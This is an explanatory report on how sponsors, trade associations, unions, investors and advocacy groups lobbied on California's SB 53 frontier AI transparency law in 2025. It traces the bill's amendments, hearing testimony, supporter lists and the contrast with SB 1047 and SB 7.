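# How trade associations, investors and advocacy groups lobbied on California's SB 53

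## What was SB 53, and how can outside groups shape a California bill?

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a law on the safety of the most powerful AI models. Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, was the bill's author, meaning the legislator who carried it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. Many of the organizations that fought over its wording do not build AI models themselves. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill, and labor unions and nonprofits supported it. Business associations such as the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) and the tech industry group TechNet opposed it or pressed for changes. Venture-capital firms that had invested in AI startups also had an interest in which companies it would cover.

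The law applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Most of its duties fall on large developers, those with over $500 million in annual revenue. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the staff analysis of the final text, large developers must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that states whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. The law sets no safety standard of its own. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful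 human oversight, or by escaping control. With each new frontier model, large developers must publish a transparency report that summarizes their risk assessments, while smaller frontier developers must publish a much less detailed one. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone, to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. No frontier developer may retaliate against the employees who handle these risks for reporting a danger. Large developers that break the rules face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law also creates a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups.

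### The 2024 bill and the governor's experts

SB 53 was Wiener's second attempt, after a much stricter 2024 bill, SB 1047. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024) lists the bill's sponsors as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, and its opponents as Chamber of Progress, a tech industry group, and a coalition of industry associations. SB 1047 regulated developers' conduct, while SB 53 would mostly require disclosure. Under SB 1047, developers would have needed safeguards before training a large model, including the ability to shut it down completely. They would also have had to hire outside auditors and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If a model caused harm, or threatened to, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train it, and 30 percent for a repeat offense.

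Both houses passed SB 1047 and Newsom vetoed it. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialized ones might turn out to be just as dangerous, and that its rules were not based on evidence about how AI systems were developing. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. Anyone planning to lobby on a second bill could see from the message that he shared the bill's goal and why he had rejected its approach.

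Newsom then convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their final report, the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, came out in June 2025. It called for more openness about companies' safety practices, a system for reporting incidents, stronger whistleblower protection and independent evaluation, but it did not endorse any bill.

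Both sides cited the report anyway. In a letter that the Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) excerpts at length, the sponsors and their allies matched each of the report's recommendations to a part of the bill. CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association quoted the report's warning against basing rules on a developer's size, as SB 53 does with its revenue threshold. The report was broad enough to support both sides, and because the governor had commissioned it, quoting it carried more weight in Sacramento than a lobbyist's own opinion.

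### From January to September 2025

For its first six months, SB 53 was a small bill that protected whistleblowers at AI developers and set up the CalCompute consortium. It did not require companies to publish safety plans. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025), written for an April hearing, records that the committee had received no timely opposition. Wiener had indicated that he would look to the Working Group for further provisions. On 8 July, about three weeks after the group's report, he amended the bill to add requirements for published safety protocols, transparency reports and incident reporting. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), a page on a legislation-tracking site, gives the full sequence.

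| Date in 2025 | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 7 January | Wiener introduces SB 53 | |
| 25 March | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 13–0 |
| 8 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | 13–0 |
| 23 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | 6–0 |
| 28 May | Senate floor | 37–0 |
| 1 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 12–0 |
| 8 July | Wiener adds the safety and transparency rules | |
| 16 July | Assembly privacy committee, first hearing | 10–0 |
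| 29 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11–1 |
| 5 September | Major amendments on the Assembly floor | |
| 11 September | Assembly privacy committee, second hearing | 12–1 |
| 12 September | Assembly floor | 59–7 |
| 13 September | Senate agrees to the Assembly's version | 29–8 |
| 29 September | Newsom signs | |

The Senate voted 37–0 for a version of the bill that did not include the safety rules, so that vote is not evidence that 37 senators wanted them. The Senate voted on those rules once, in the final 29–8 vote, when it could only accept or reject the Assembly's text.

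The legislature passed the rules less than ten weeks after they first appeared in print. At the July hearing Jacqui Irwin, an Assembly member who had not voted for SB 1047, complained that the committee had had about a week to review the material, and told Wiener to spend the next two months resolving his differences with the opposition. Most of the bargaining had to happen in that period.

Three steps in this process changed the text. At the first privacy committee hearing, Wiener accepted the committee's amendments, which included yearly independent audits from 2030 and an annual revenue threshold of $100 million. The bill then went to the Appropriations Committee, which weighs what bills cost the state, and was placed on its "suspense file" on 20 August. The California State Assembly's *Senate Second Reading File* (2025) shows that the committee placed a batch of other bills there the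 same day and voted on them together on 29 August. SB 53 came out amended again. The largest rewrite followed on 5 September, when the Assembly removed the audits and narrowed the bill in several other ways. Under Assembly Rule 77.2, a bill that changes this much on the floor can go back to committee, so the groups got a second hearing. No amendments followed, and Newsom signed the 5 September text.

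### Where a group can intervene

An outside group has the most influence on a bill if it is involved from the start. In California, a bill's sponsor is an organization that proposes it, helps draft it and campaigns for it. LegiScan and many other trackers use "sponsor" for the legislators instead, while the Senate's analyses list the outside groups as the bill's "source". SB 53's sponsors were Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Encode, then called Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action had also sponsored SB 1047. Sponsors also get the main speaking slots at hearings. The privacy committee allowed each side two main witnesses at each of its two hearings on SB 53, and sponsors filled three of the supporters' four places. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action spoke at both hearings, and Adam Billen of Encode spoke at the second.

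Everyone else starts by registering a position, either in writing or by speaking at a hearing, and committee staff list the group's name at the back of their analysis. Positions include "support," "oppose" and "oppose unless amended," which means the group will oppose the bill unless its author makes the changes the group names. CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association took this last position in July, and each change they named was in effect an offer to negotiate. Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright, which leaves an author little to bargain with. Its representative told the July hearing, "We love CalCompute but remain opposed to the rest of the bill," according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), a transcript from the news organization's database of hearings.

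An "oppose unless amended" position still counts as opposition, and the Senate's floor analysis lists groups that hold it together with those that oppose the bill outright. A group can also keep this position after getting some of what it wanted. In September, CalChamber thanked Wiener for his work on the bill but stayed at "oppose unless amended".

Outside groups make most of their argument in letters. Staff excerpt these in the bill analysis, which legislators have in front of them when they vote, so a well-organized letter can reach the committee almost intact. In the September analysis, staff gave about three pages to the joint letter from CalChamber and its two allies, including the letter's headings. For the supporters' argument, they chose a letter from Anthropic, an AI developer, rather than anything from the sponsors.

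Spoken testimony is short by comparison. The privacy committee gave each main witness two minutes, and everyone after them could state only their name, organization and position. At the second hearing, CalChamber's lobbyist, Ronak Daylami, did not use the two minutes. She said that her remaining concerns were in the letter and thanked the staff for covering them in the analysis, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025) for 11 September. Testimony matters more when a legislator takes up its points. Irwin, whose later vote was not certain, made a request in July that probably helped the business groups more than anything their own witnesses said that day.

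Outside groups negotiate the details in private, mainly with the bill's author and the author's staff, because an author can accept amendments without being forced to by a vote. Wiener said in July that he was seeking comments from large companies, startups, researchers and investors, and that his office had been "incessantly pestering" industry for proposals. Groups can also lobby committee staff, because a committee can ask for its own amendments before it passes a bill, as one did with SB 53 in July.

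The governor acts last and can sign or veto a bill. SB 1047's opponents lost in both houses but won when Newsom vetoed it. After that, negotiations over SB 53 involved his administration before the bill reached his desk. Wiener said at the July hearing that, given the veto, he had to make sure the administration was on board. In September Billen described the final amendments as "the result of negotiations both with the Governor's admin and stakeholders". A group that wanted a change in August could therefore ask Wiener or the governor's office, and either might get it into the text.

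### What the public record contains

The analyses, transcripts and successive versions of the bill are good evidence of what each group publicly asked for and when, and of how the text changed. They are weaker evidence of why it changed. If a group wrote in July to request a change and the bill included it in September, the request may have worked, or the governor's office may have wanted the same change for its own reasons. No minutes of the negotiations over the text are public.

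The lists of supporters and opponents also need careful reading. The privacy committee's September list includes Encode under three versions of its name. It counts Chamber of Progress among the opponents, but the Senate's list from the same week does not. The Bay Area Council, a business group, spoke against the bill in July but appears on neither list. Staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the last amendments, and the sponsors' letter in the Senate analysis still describes incident reports to the Attorney General, a provision that the 5 September text had replaced. Records of the 16 July vote also differ. The official roll call, in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2025), lists ten names in favor, but the bill's history and Bloomberg Law's same-day report, *California Lawmakers Beef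 Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025), give the vote as 9–0. The transcripts contain errors too. In the July transcript, TechNet's witness worries about "small lotus tools", presumably meaning low-risk tools.

A bigger gap is what the companies behind the trade associations thought of the bill. Daylami told the July hearing that CalChamber was still discussing the amendments with its members and that some members had concerns, but did not name them. In September Diane Dixon, the committee's vice chair, asked Wiener why the large platforms were not taking a position on the bill. He replied that he could not speak for them.

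## Who sponsored the bill, and what did the sponsors do?

Two of SB 53's three sponsors had also sponsored the earlier bill, SB 1047. One of the founders of the third, the Secure AI Project, had worked on SB 1047 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which sponsored that bill.

### The three organizations

Encode, a youth-led group founded in California, campaigns for safer AI. Sneha Revanur is its founder and president. Three of its vice presidents spoke publicly about SB 53: Adam Billen, Sunny Gandhi and Nathan Calvin, who is also its general counsel. Before joining Encode, Calvin worked at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a research organization. According to his Encode staff biography, while there he led the work with Wiener and Encode on SB 1047, the earlier bill. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice nonprofit, credited him with helping to shape that bill when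 it interviewed him in August 2024.

Encode worked in Washington as well as Sacramento. In a press release on 9 July 2025, Encode (2025) said it had played a leading part in defeating a proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI laws, which would have blocked bills like SB 53. It cited five open letters in a month and a half, representing more than 150 organizations and 850 parents. Encode's funding also became an issue in a dispute during which OpenAI subpoenaed the group.

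The Secure AI Project was less visible at the hearings, but it was the named author of the sponsors' main letter. Thomas Woodside, a machine learning specialist, is a co-founder and its senior policy adviser. Nick Beckstead is another co-founder and its chief executive, according to *Secure AI Project Endorses Tom Steyer for Governor*, a press release from Steyer's campaign in the 2026 race. Woodside, like Calvin, had worked on SB 1047 at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. In Precision-Guided Podcast's *Legislating Artificial Intelligence*, he and Gandhi discussed lobbying legislators for that bill and amending it after feedback. The Secure AI Project seems to have hired outside lobbyists for SB 53. Meagan Subers registered its support in July. Doug Subers did so in September, when Meagan spoke for another supporter, the Omidyar Network.

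Encode and the Secure AI Project mostly talked about dangerous models and what their developers disclose, while Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California Action, mostly talked about who owns the computers. In Encode's July press release, she said only a handful of wealthy tech companies could use cloud computing freely, and she described CalCompute as a "public option" for it.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund did not sponsor SB 53, but two people who had worked on SB 1047 at the fund were now working for SB 53's sponsors. They already knew Wiener's office, and they had seen both houses pass SB 1047 and the governor veto it.

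### What the sponsors asked for in the spring

No public record shows which clauses the sponsors drafted, and the legislature does not publish the names of those who write each change. When a local news outlet asked for records that might show who had influenced the bill, the Senate Rules Committee released only letters to other committees, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The committee cited a legal exemption and disclosed no direct communications with Wiener or his staff.

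The sponsors' own letters are better evidence of what they wanted. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the staff analysis for the April hearing, excerpts the first letter. At the time, the bill covered only whistleblowers and CalCompute. In the letter, the sponsors and their allies argued that AI researchers and engineers would probably be the first to know if a product was dangerous, but broad non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements could stop them from warning the authorities.

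They then explained why existing law was not enough. California already protects employees who report violations of the law. In an established industry, a serious safety hazard is likely to violate some law or regulation, so an employee who reports it is protected. AI developers face so few rules that a dangerous practice may be legal, so an employee who reports it may have no protection. The sponsors wanted to also protect employees who report catastrophic risks or false statements about safety.

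The bill also required companies to set up an anonymous internal channel for such reports. The sponsors wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft already had internal reporting processes, so the requirement would only write an emerging norm into law. They later made the same argument about most of the July amendments.

### The July letter

After Wiener added the safety and transparency rules, the Secure AI Project and its allies wrote a longer letter. It appears in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for the 16 July hearing. The sponsors built the letter around four recommendations from the governor's experts.

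The sponsors began with the bill's requirement that large developers publish and follow a safety and security protocol. The experts had written that the public needs to know what risks a model carries, what its developer has done about them, and how the two relate. The sponsors pointed out that the bill did not tell companies which technical standards to use. They wrote that some of the protocol's required contents, such as how a company manages the risks of using its own models internally, came directly from the experts' report, and that others came from an index that Stanford researchers use to grade companies on transparency.

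The bill also matched the experts' views on tests before release. The experts thought the results should be public, partly because people may take the mere existence of such tests as an assurance of safety. The bill required developers to publish a transparency report with those results for each new model. If a release would pose a catastrophic risk, the developer also had to explain why it was going ahead.

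The experts had recommended mandatory incident reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. The bill similarly required developers to report critical safety incidents to the Attorney General and let members of the public submit their own reports.

Finally, the experts and the bill both addressed whistleblower protection. The experts had noticed the gap that the sponsors described in April: an employee might see the company break its own safety policy, which can be dangerous without being illegal. The bill protected employees who reported a catastrophic risk or a violation of SB 53.

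The sponsors also answered the objection that the bill would be a burden. They wrote that only companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars or more on training would have to comply, and that the bill would require little that those companies weren't already doing voluntarily. Encode's press release named Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that had made such commitments. This argument makes it awkward for those companies to call the rules unworkable. But it also suggests that the bill would change little at companies that keep their commitments, and would mainly stop companies from quietly dropping them.

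### How good was the match?

The sponsors admitted in their first sentence that the report did not endorse any specific legislation. The four matches are still fairly close, though the fourth is less close than the others. The sponsors wrote that the experts recommended stronger whistleblower protections, but the passage they quoted says only that policymakers "may consider" covering more kinds of activity.

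The similarity between the bill and the report is weaker evidence that the bill grew out of the report. The experts' recommendations mostly mirrored the policies that Newsom had just vetoed, without the legal liability, according to Transformer's September 2025 article *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. SB 53's whistleblower protections were also published months before the final report. The sponsors already wanted most of these policies, and the report gave them a new, more respectable source to cite.

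They also left out advice that conflicted with the bill. The experts doubted that the amount of computing used to train a model was a good measure of its danger. They wrote that, if regulators used it at all, it might work best as a first filter to find companies that deserved a closer look. The 8 July version of the bill used it as the only test of which companies were covered. CalChamber and its allies quoted the experts' advice on this point in their own letter.

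Both sides quoted the report's point that the law's thresholds should be easy to update. The sponsors used it to justify letting the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation. The business groups agreed that the law should adapt but objected to giving the Attorney General that much power over who had to obey it. In the passages either side quoted, the experts did not say who should update the thresholds.

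The sponsors' letter did not ask for independent audits either, although independent evaluation was one of the experts' main themes and SB 1047 had required audits. The privacy committee added an audit requirement on 16 July, and its staff cited the report as the reason. The letter does not show why the sponsors left audits out. They may have wanted them but judged them too much to ask for after the veto, or they may have known that the committee would propose them.

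The letter was still useful lobbying because it gave legislators who remembered the veto a reason to think this bill would be different, and it gave Newsom a way to sign a Wiener bill while following advice he had commissioned himself.

### The July testimony

The supporters' two witnesses at the 16 July hearing covered different parts of the bill, with Steve Newman speaking about safety. Newman, a software entrepreneur testifying in a personal capacity, had co-founded eight startups, including Writely, which became Google Docs. According to the CalMatters transcript, he said he had never seen a technology that its own builders understood so poorly, and called AI development as much alchemy as engineering. He argued that because nobody could predict when catastrophic risks would appear, the state needed the information that the bill's reporting rules and whistleblower protections would supply.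 He also said that OpenAI, in its own safety framework, anticipated systems that would soon be capable of severe harm.

Newman was a shrewd choice for a committee worried about driving innovation out of California, though he was already familiar with the subject. He had discussed SB 1047 with Calvin and Dean Ball, a prominent critic of that bill, on The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047*, and Encode had quoted him in its press release the week before the hearing.

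Olle spent her two minutes on CalCompute. She said that computing power enables or limits AI research more than anything else, and that a few companies control it. Her main example was that Stanford had 300 of the specialized chips that AI needs, while Microsoft had 1.8 million. She argued that the gap also draws researchers away from public problems and into private companies. She offered Empire AI, a computing consortium in New York, as a model, and said more than 200 researchers there were already working on problems such as climate models and cancer diagnosis.

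She gave no source for the chip numbers, and the comparison is loose because Microsoft rents computing to customers as well as using it for research. But the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff had quoted other figures with a gap of about the same size. They came from a 2024 Washington Post article, which reported that one Stanford research group had 68 chips while Meta aimed to buy 350,000, about 5,000 times as many.

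### Why CalCompute was useful

The sponsors' July letter tied every major part of the bill except CalCompute to the governor's experts. For CalCompute, the letter pointed to New York's project. Olle said the Little Hoover Commission, a state watchdog, had made CalCompute the top recommendation of its AI report. She also told the committee that the idea had drawn almost universal support in 2024, when it was part of SB 1047.

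Chamber of Progress supported CalCompute, the public computing cluster proposed in SB 53, though it opposed everything else in the bill. Others had more direct reasons to support CalCompute. The bill told the planners to try to place it within the University of California, and let the university accept private donations for it. The university was not on the Senate Judiciary Committee's list of supporters in April, but it registered its support at the July hearing. Of the 14 seats on the planning consortium, three were for labor organizations and three for groups such as ethicists and consumer advocates. Startups and academics stood to gain cheaper computing.

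Promising CalCompute also committed the state to little spending, because SB 53 provides only for planning the public computing cluster, and only if the legislature funds that work. The state's Government Operations Agency estimated that the planning would cost $2.5 million, according to the Senate Rules Committee. The Transformer article called the proposal uncontroversial but probably unfeasible.

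Wiener could point to CalCompute when members asked about innovation. In September, Diane Dixon asked him how legislators could be sure they were not stifling it. He replied that the bill was "very light touch", that companies could redact trade secrets, and that CalCompute would help small innovators who could not afford computing. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, called CalCompute the one part of the bill everyone should agree on.

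Judging by the hearings, the bill's plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, did not change any opponent's position. It more likely helped win votes from legislators who had no strong view on AI safety and could tell their constituents they had voted for a public resource. That is hard to test, because the Assembly never voted on the safety rules without it.

### September: what the sponsors lost

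The bill had changed a great deal by the second hearing, where Billen took Newman's place. He told the committee that he had recently brought 20 high school and college students to Sacramento because they feared that AI was following the same path as unregulated social media. He said that SB 53 would be the first law to hold companies to their promises on testing and transparency. Olle then repeated most of her July testimony and said that CalCompute had not changed.

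By September, the parts of the bill that the July letter had defended had changed. The table compares the July and September texts, as committee staff described them in their July analysis and in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) for the 11 September hearing.

| Part of the bill | When the sponsors wrote their letter | As it passed |
|---|---|---|
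| Safety plans | Developers describe tests, safeguards and cybersecurity "in specific detail" | Developers describe their approach to each topic |
| Reports on new models | Results of risk assessments, and the reasons for any release that poses a catastrophic risk | Summaries of the assessments and their results; smaller developers publish basic facts |
| Incident reports | Cover any theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work | Cover theft only if it causes death or injury |
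| Whistleblowers | Include contractors, unpaid advisers and board members who work on catastrophic risk | Only employees whose job is to manage the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Updating who is covered | The Attorney General can do it by regulation | The Department of Technology advises and the legislature decides |

All four matches remained in the law, which still requires safety plans, reports on new models and incident reports, and protects some whistleblowers. But each provision requires less of large developers than the version the sponsors had defended. The law also leaves out the audits that the committee had added in July.

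Billen told the committee that the last amendments answered good-faith concerns about how the bill treated large developers, added transparency rules for small ones, and brought the bill closer to the experts' recommendations. He was right about the rules for small developers. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold now had to publish some information, which partly addressed the experts' worry that small companies can build dangerous models. His claim that the bill moved closer to the recommendations is doubtful if it covers all the changes since July. Committee staff wrote that the deleted audits had been in line with the experts' emphasis on independent evaluation, and Billen did not mention the audits. Those changes also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, although the experts had advised against using company size to decide who is covered.

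### How the sponsors explained the concessions

Gandhi gave the fullest public explanation, which concerned the whistleblower rules. He told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team to consider the damage insiders could do by revealing proprietary information. He said that if the law protected too many people, many more might use it unfairly against the companies. Encode wanted to protect the public but also took seriously the developers' wish to protect trade secrets and avoid being "dragged in public or in private because of whistleblowers."

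A bill's sponsor rarely makes the regulated companies' case so sympathetically. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the sponsors' April letter, which warned that companies were using contracts to keep employees quiet. Two groups that had supported earlier versions, Oakland Privacy and The Signals Network, told the same reporter that they regretted the change. In comparing SB 53 with other industries' laws, the reporter slightly overstates its limits by saying that it gives no protection before harm occurs. A covered employee who reasonably believes that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger can report it in advance. But the bill does exclude contractors, and committee staff noted that this leaves outside testers and auditors unprotected.

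The whistleblower protections also matter more because the audits were removed from the bill in late August. Without audits, Transformer pointed out, the state would mostly have to rely on insiders to learn that a company was ignoring its own safety plan. Amendments in early September then reduced the number of insiders who could safely come forward.

In San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Woodside explained that developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but someone who steals its weights has full control of the model and can train those safeguards away. That is a good reason to tell the authorities about a theft before anyone gets hurt, but the final text does not require this. He defended the law as a whole as "evidence-generating policy", arguing that nobody yet knows what harms AI will cause, so the state should first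 collect the information it needs to write better rules later.

The sponsors had earlier explained concessions on SB 1047. When Wiener amended that bill in August 2024, shortly before its final votes, Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* attributed the changes to productive conversations with industry, academics and open-source developers. The governor still vetoed the bill. In 2025 the governor's office took part in the negotiations, and Johnson's *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* reported that Encode told CalMatters the office had helped shape the final amendments. Wiener's spokesman told the Public Press that the participants also included tech companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics, but Wiener's office would not say who had asked for which edit.

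The sponsors therefore cannot be credited or blamed for any single cut. Their public statements suggest they preferred a weaker law to a second veto, but they do not seem to have expected the concessions to win over the bill's opponents. "Some of these folks are just never going to be happy," Calvin told Transformer in early September. At the hearing a week later, CalChamber and TechNet still opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it again.

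## What did labor unions and the wider coalition add?

In April, Senate Judiciary Committee staff listed 16 supporters of SB 53, including its three sponsors. Nine of the other 13 were AI safety or AI policy groups, and none was a union. By the last hearing in September, the supporters also included the state's main labor federation, a dozen groups concerned with children, parents or young people, and one large AI developer.

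### How the list grew

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed 40 supporters in July and 56 in September, but each list included Encode three times, so the correct totals are 38 and 54 organizations. The table sorts them roughly, since several would fit in more than one row.

| Kind of supporter | July | September | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | 3 | 3 | Encode |
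| AI safety and AI policy groups | 15 | 17 | Redwood Research, Future of Life Institute |
| Children's, parents' and youth groups | 3 | 12 | Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction |
| Small companies and investors | 6 | 7 | Elicit, Scorecard |
| Privacy, whistleblower and tech accountability groups | 4 | 6 | Oakland Privacy, TechEquity Action |
| Unions | 2 | 3 | SEIU California |
| Universities and university labs | 2 | 2 | University of California |
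| Large AI developers | 0 | 1 | Anthropic |
| Others | 3 | 3 | Indivisible California StateStrong |

Every organization on the July list was still on it in September, although Wiener had narrowed the bill a good deal in between. Even Oakland Privacy and The Signals Network, which later regretted the cuts to whistleblower protection, remained.

Nine of the 16 newcomers were children's, parents' or youth groups, and they seem to have joined very late. These nine and two new privacy groups appear on the Assembly committee's list for 11 September but not on the list that the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) verified on 9 September. This does not prove that they joined that week, because the lists differ in other ways. For example, only the Senate's list includes the California Democratic Party and the Little Hoover Commission. If the 11 groups did join that week, the final text was already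 in print, so they could not influence the wording but could still help with the last votes and with the governor.

The lists also give every supporter one line, whatever its size, so the Brandes Lab, a research group at New York University, gets as much space as the California Federation of Labor Unions. The federation represents more than 1,300 unions and 2.3 million workers, according to KQED's *Political Breakdown*.

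### What the unions did for SB 53

Three labor organizations backed the bill. SEIU California, the state council of the Service Employees International Union, and the Iron Workers' district council were on the July list. The Labor Federation was not, but the CalMatters transcript of the 16 July hearing shows its representative, Ivan Fernandez, stating his name, his organization and that he was "in support", in the form the committee's rules required.

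The closest thing to a public explanation from the unions is a joint letter of 7 August, posted by Encode (2025), to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Its 34 signatories included the Labor Federation and the Iron Workers but not SEIU California. Most of the letter repeats the sponsors' July argument that the bill followed the advice of the governor's experts. It does not mention jobs, wages or the labor seats on the CalCompute consortium.

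The new arguments were about money, the Appropriations Committee's main concern. The signatories pointed out that CalCompute would cost nothing unless the legislature chose to fund it. They also claimed that if the state enforced the law and won a penalty, the money would more than cover the cost of the bill. That claim was optimistic, because the Senate's analysts reported that the Department of Justice expected to need about $2 million a year for eight staff, and it would have to pay them whether or not any company broke the law.

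The unions were also missing from the bill's publicity. After the legislature passed SB 53, Senator Scott Wiener's office published *What They Are Saying*, which quoted eight supporters, none of them from a union. The eight were academics, startup founders, and executives from Common Sense Media and the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investor.

### What the bill offered workers

Protecting whistleblowers is a familiar union cause, but by September SB 53's protections covered only frontier developers' employees who worked on risk, and excluded contractors. Very few of the covered employees probably belong to the unions that supported the bill.

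The unions had more to gain from CalCompute. The Speaker of the Assembly appoints three labor representatives to its planning consortium. In July, the privacy committee's staff noted that the consortium had to follow labor laws and report on how CalCompute could prioritize the existing public-sector workforce. If the state built the cluster, public employees could get work that might otherwise go to a private cloud company. SEIU had an interest in that because its locals include the California State University Employees Union.

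These gains were modest, because the consortium's members are unpaid, it dissolves once it delivers its report, and none of this happens without funding. The public-workforce provisions and the Speaker's three appointments were already in the bill in April, before any union appeared on a list of supporters, so they were not a reward for the unions' support in July. Unions may have asked for them earlier, perhaps while SB 1047 was under discussion, since that bill also planned a public cluster, but no public document shows that they did.

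On this evidence, the unions mostly just endorsed SB 53, though an endorsement can still be useful. When Johnson summarized the bill for CalMatters, he listed only a few supporters, including SEIU and "several groups concerned that AI can go rogue and harm people". Without supporters like SEIU, opponents could more easily have dismissed the coalition as AI safety specialists and their allies.

### The AI bill that labor fought for

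The unions put far more effort into SB 7, Senator Jerry McNerney's "No Robo Bosses Act", than into SB 53. In July, Fortune (2025) reported that the Labor Federation supported SB 7. Unions elsewhere had similar priorities. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) described unions across the country pressing state lawmakers to restrict AI in the workplace, and the Teamsters in Massachusetts backing a bill to require a human safety operator in autonomous vehicles.

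SB 7 dealt with software that manages workers. Employers would have had to tell workers before using it to make decisions about their employment. A person would have had to review any automated decision to discipline or fire someone, or to cut off a gig worker's access to an app, and find other evidence to support it. Workers could also have asked once a year for the data the software had collected on them over the previous 12 months.

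On 3 October a coalition wrote to Newsom asking him to sign it. The letter was posted by EFF (2025), a digital rights group and one of the signatories. Of the 37 signatories, 19 were unions or union bodies, representing teachers, nurses, firefighters, film crews, machinists and grocery workers, among others. Lorena Gonzalez, the Labor Federation's president, signed first, and SEIU California also signed. The letter gives detailed workplace examples, which the SB 53 letter lacks. It describes Amazon delivery drivers who said they had lost their jobs over traffic jams and locked apartment complexes, and nurses whom gig companies had cut off for missing shifts when they were sick.

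Newsom vetoed SB 7 on 13 October, two weeks after signing SB 53. According to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025), he shared McNerney's concerns but thought the rules too broad. Comparing the two bills is an imperfect test of labor's influence, because SB 7 would have affected employers in every industry, while most of SB 53's duties fall on a handful of AI companies. But Newsom vetoed the AI bill the unions cared about most, so their much quieter support for SB 53 seems unlikely to have decided whether he signed it.

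### The social media argument

The children's groups made their main contribution on 24 September, five days before Newsom signed the bill, when 23 organizations sent him a letter that Encode (2025) posted. The first two signatories were Design It For Us, a youth-led group that campaigns for safer social media, and Encode. The bill's other two sponsors did not sign, and neither did any union. The signatories included the eleven groups that had joined the Assembly's list late.

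Drawing on their own experience, the signatories wrote that policymakers had failed fifteen years earlier to see what social media would do to young people, and that the companies that profited from it were now leading the race to build advanced AI. They argued that if rules like SB 53's had existed then, the public would have known what those companies were doing, or refusing to do, about the dangers. Whistleblowers such as former Facebook employees Frances Haugen and Arturo Béjar could also have come forward years sooner without fearing for their careers, they wrote. The signatories added that large internet companies were already building their most advanced AI into services that millions of young people use.

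This is a good argument for acting early, but a weaker one for SB 53. The bill is about the risk of a catastrophe in a single incident, while the harm that these groups blame on social media built up slowly across millions of users. A social media law with the same definitions would not have made companies publish what they knew about teenagers' mental health or protected an employee who reported it. The claim about "the same companies" fits Meta and Google, but OpenAI and Anthropic did not start in social media.

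The second half of the letter reuses the sponsors' earlier text, which mistakenly says that companies would report incidents to the Attorney General. Near the beginning of the letter, the signatories correctly name the Office of Emergency Services.

Common Sense Media and Mothers Against Media Addiction were less forgiving about SB 243, a bill regulating companion chatbots that was closer to their own work. After legislators weakened it, both groups withdrew their support and turned to another bill, AB 1064, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Tech Bills California Governor Newsom Signed or Vetoed in 2025*. Yet both backed the narrowed SB 53. Common Sense Media had supported it since July, and Mothers Against Media Addiction seems to have joined only after the cuts. They may have thought the remaining provisions were worth having, or they may have had less at stake in the bill. The letter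 gave Newsom a way to defend SB 53 to parents who had never thought about AI and biological weapons.

### What the polls measured

Neither the coalition's August letter nor its September letter cites a poll. The supporters' best-known polling numbers came from the fight over SB 1047. In 2024, 77 percent of likely California voters supported that bill as the poll described it, and 55 percent of all respondents supported it strongly, according to *California Likely Voter Survey*, a memo on the results. That September, Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) reported 80 percent support nationwide. The organization, an affiliate of one of SB 53's sponsors, had paid for the poll.

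The 80 percent figure should be treated with some caution. YouGov (2024) surveyed 1,136 registered voters nationwide, most of whom would never vote for or against Newsom. It asked whether he should sign or reject the bill and reported only those two answers. On the previous question, 10 percent said they were not sure what they thought of the bill.

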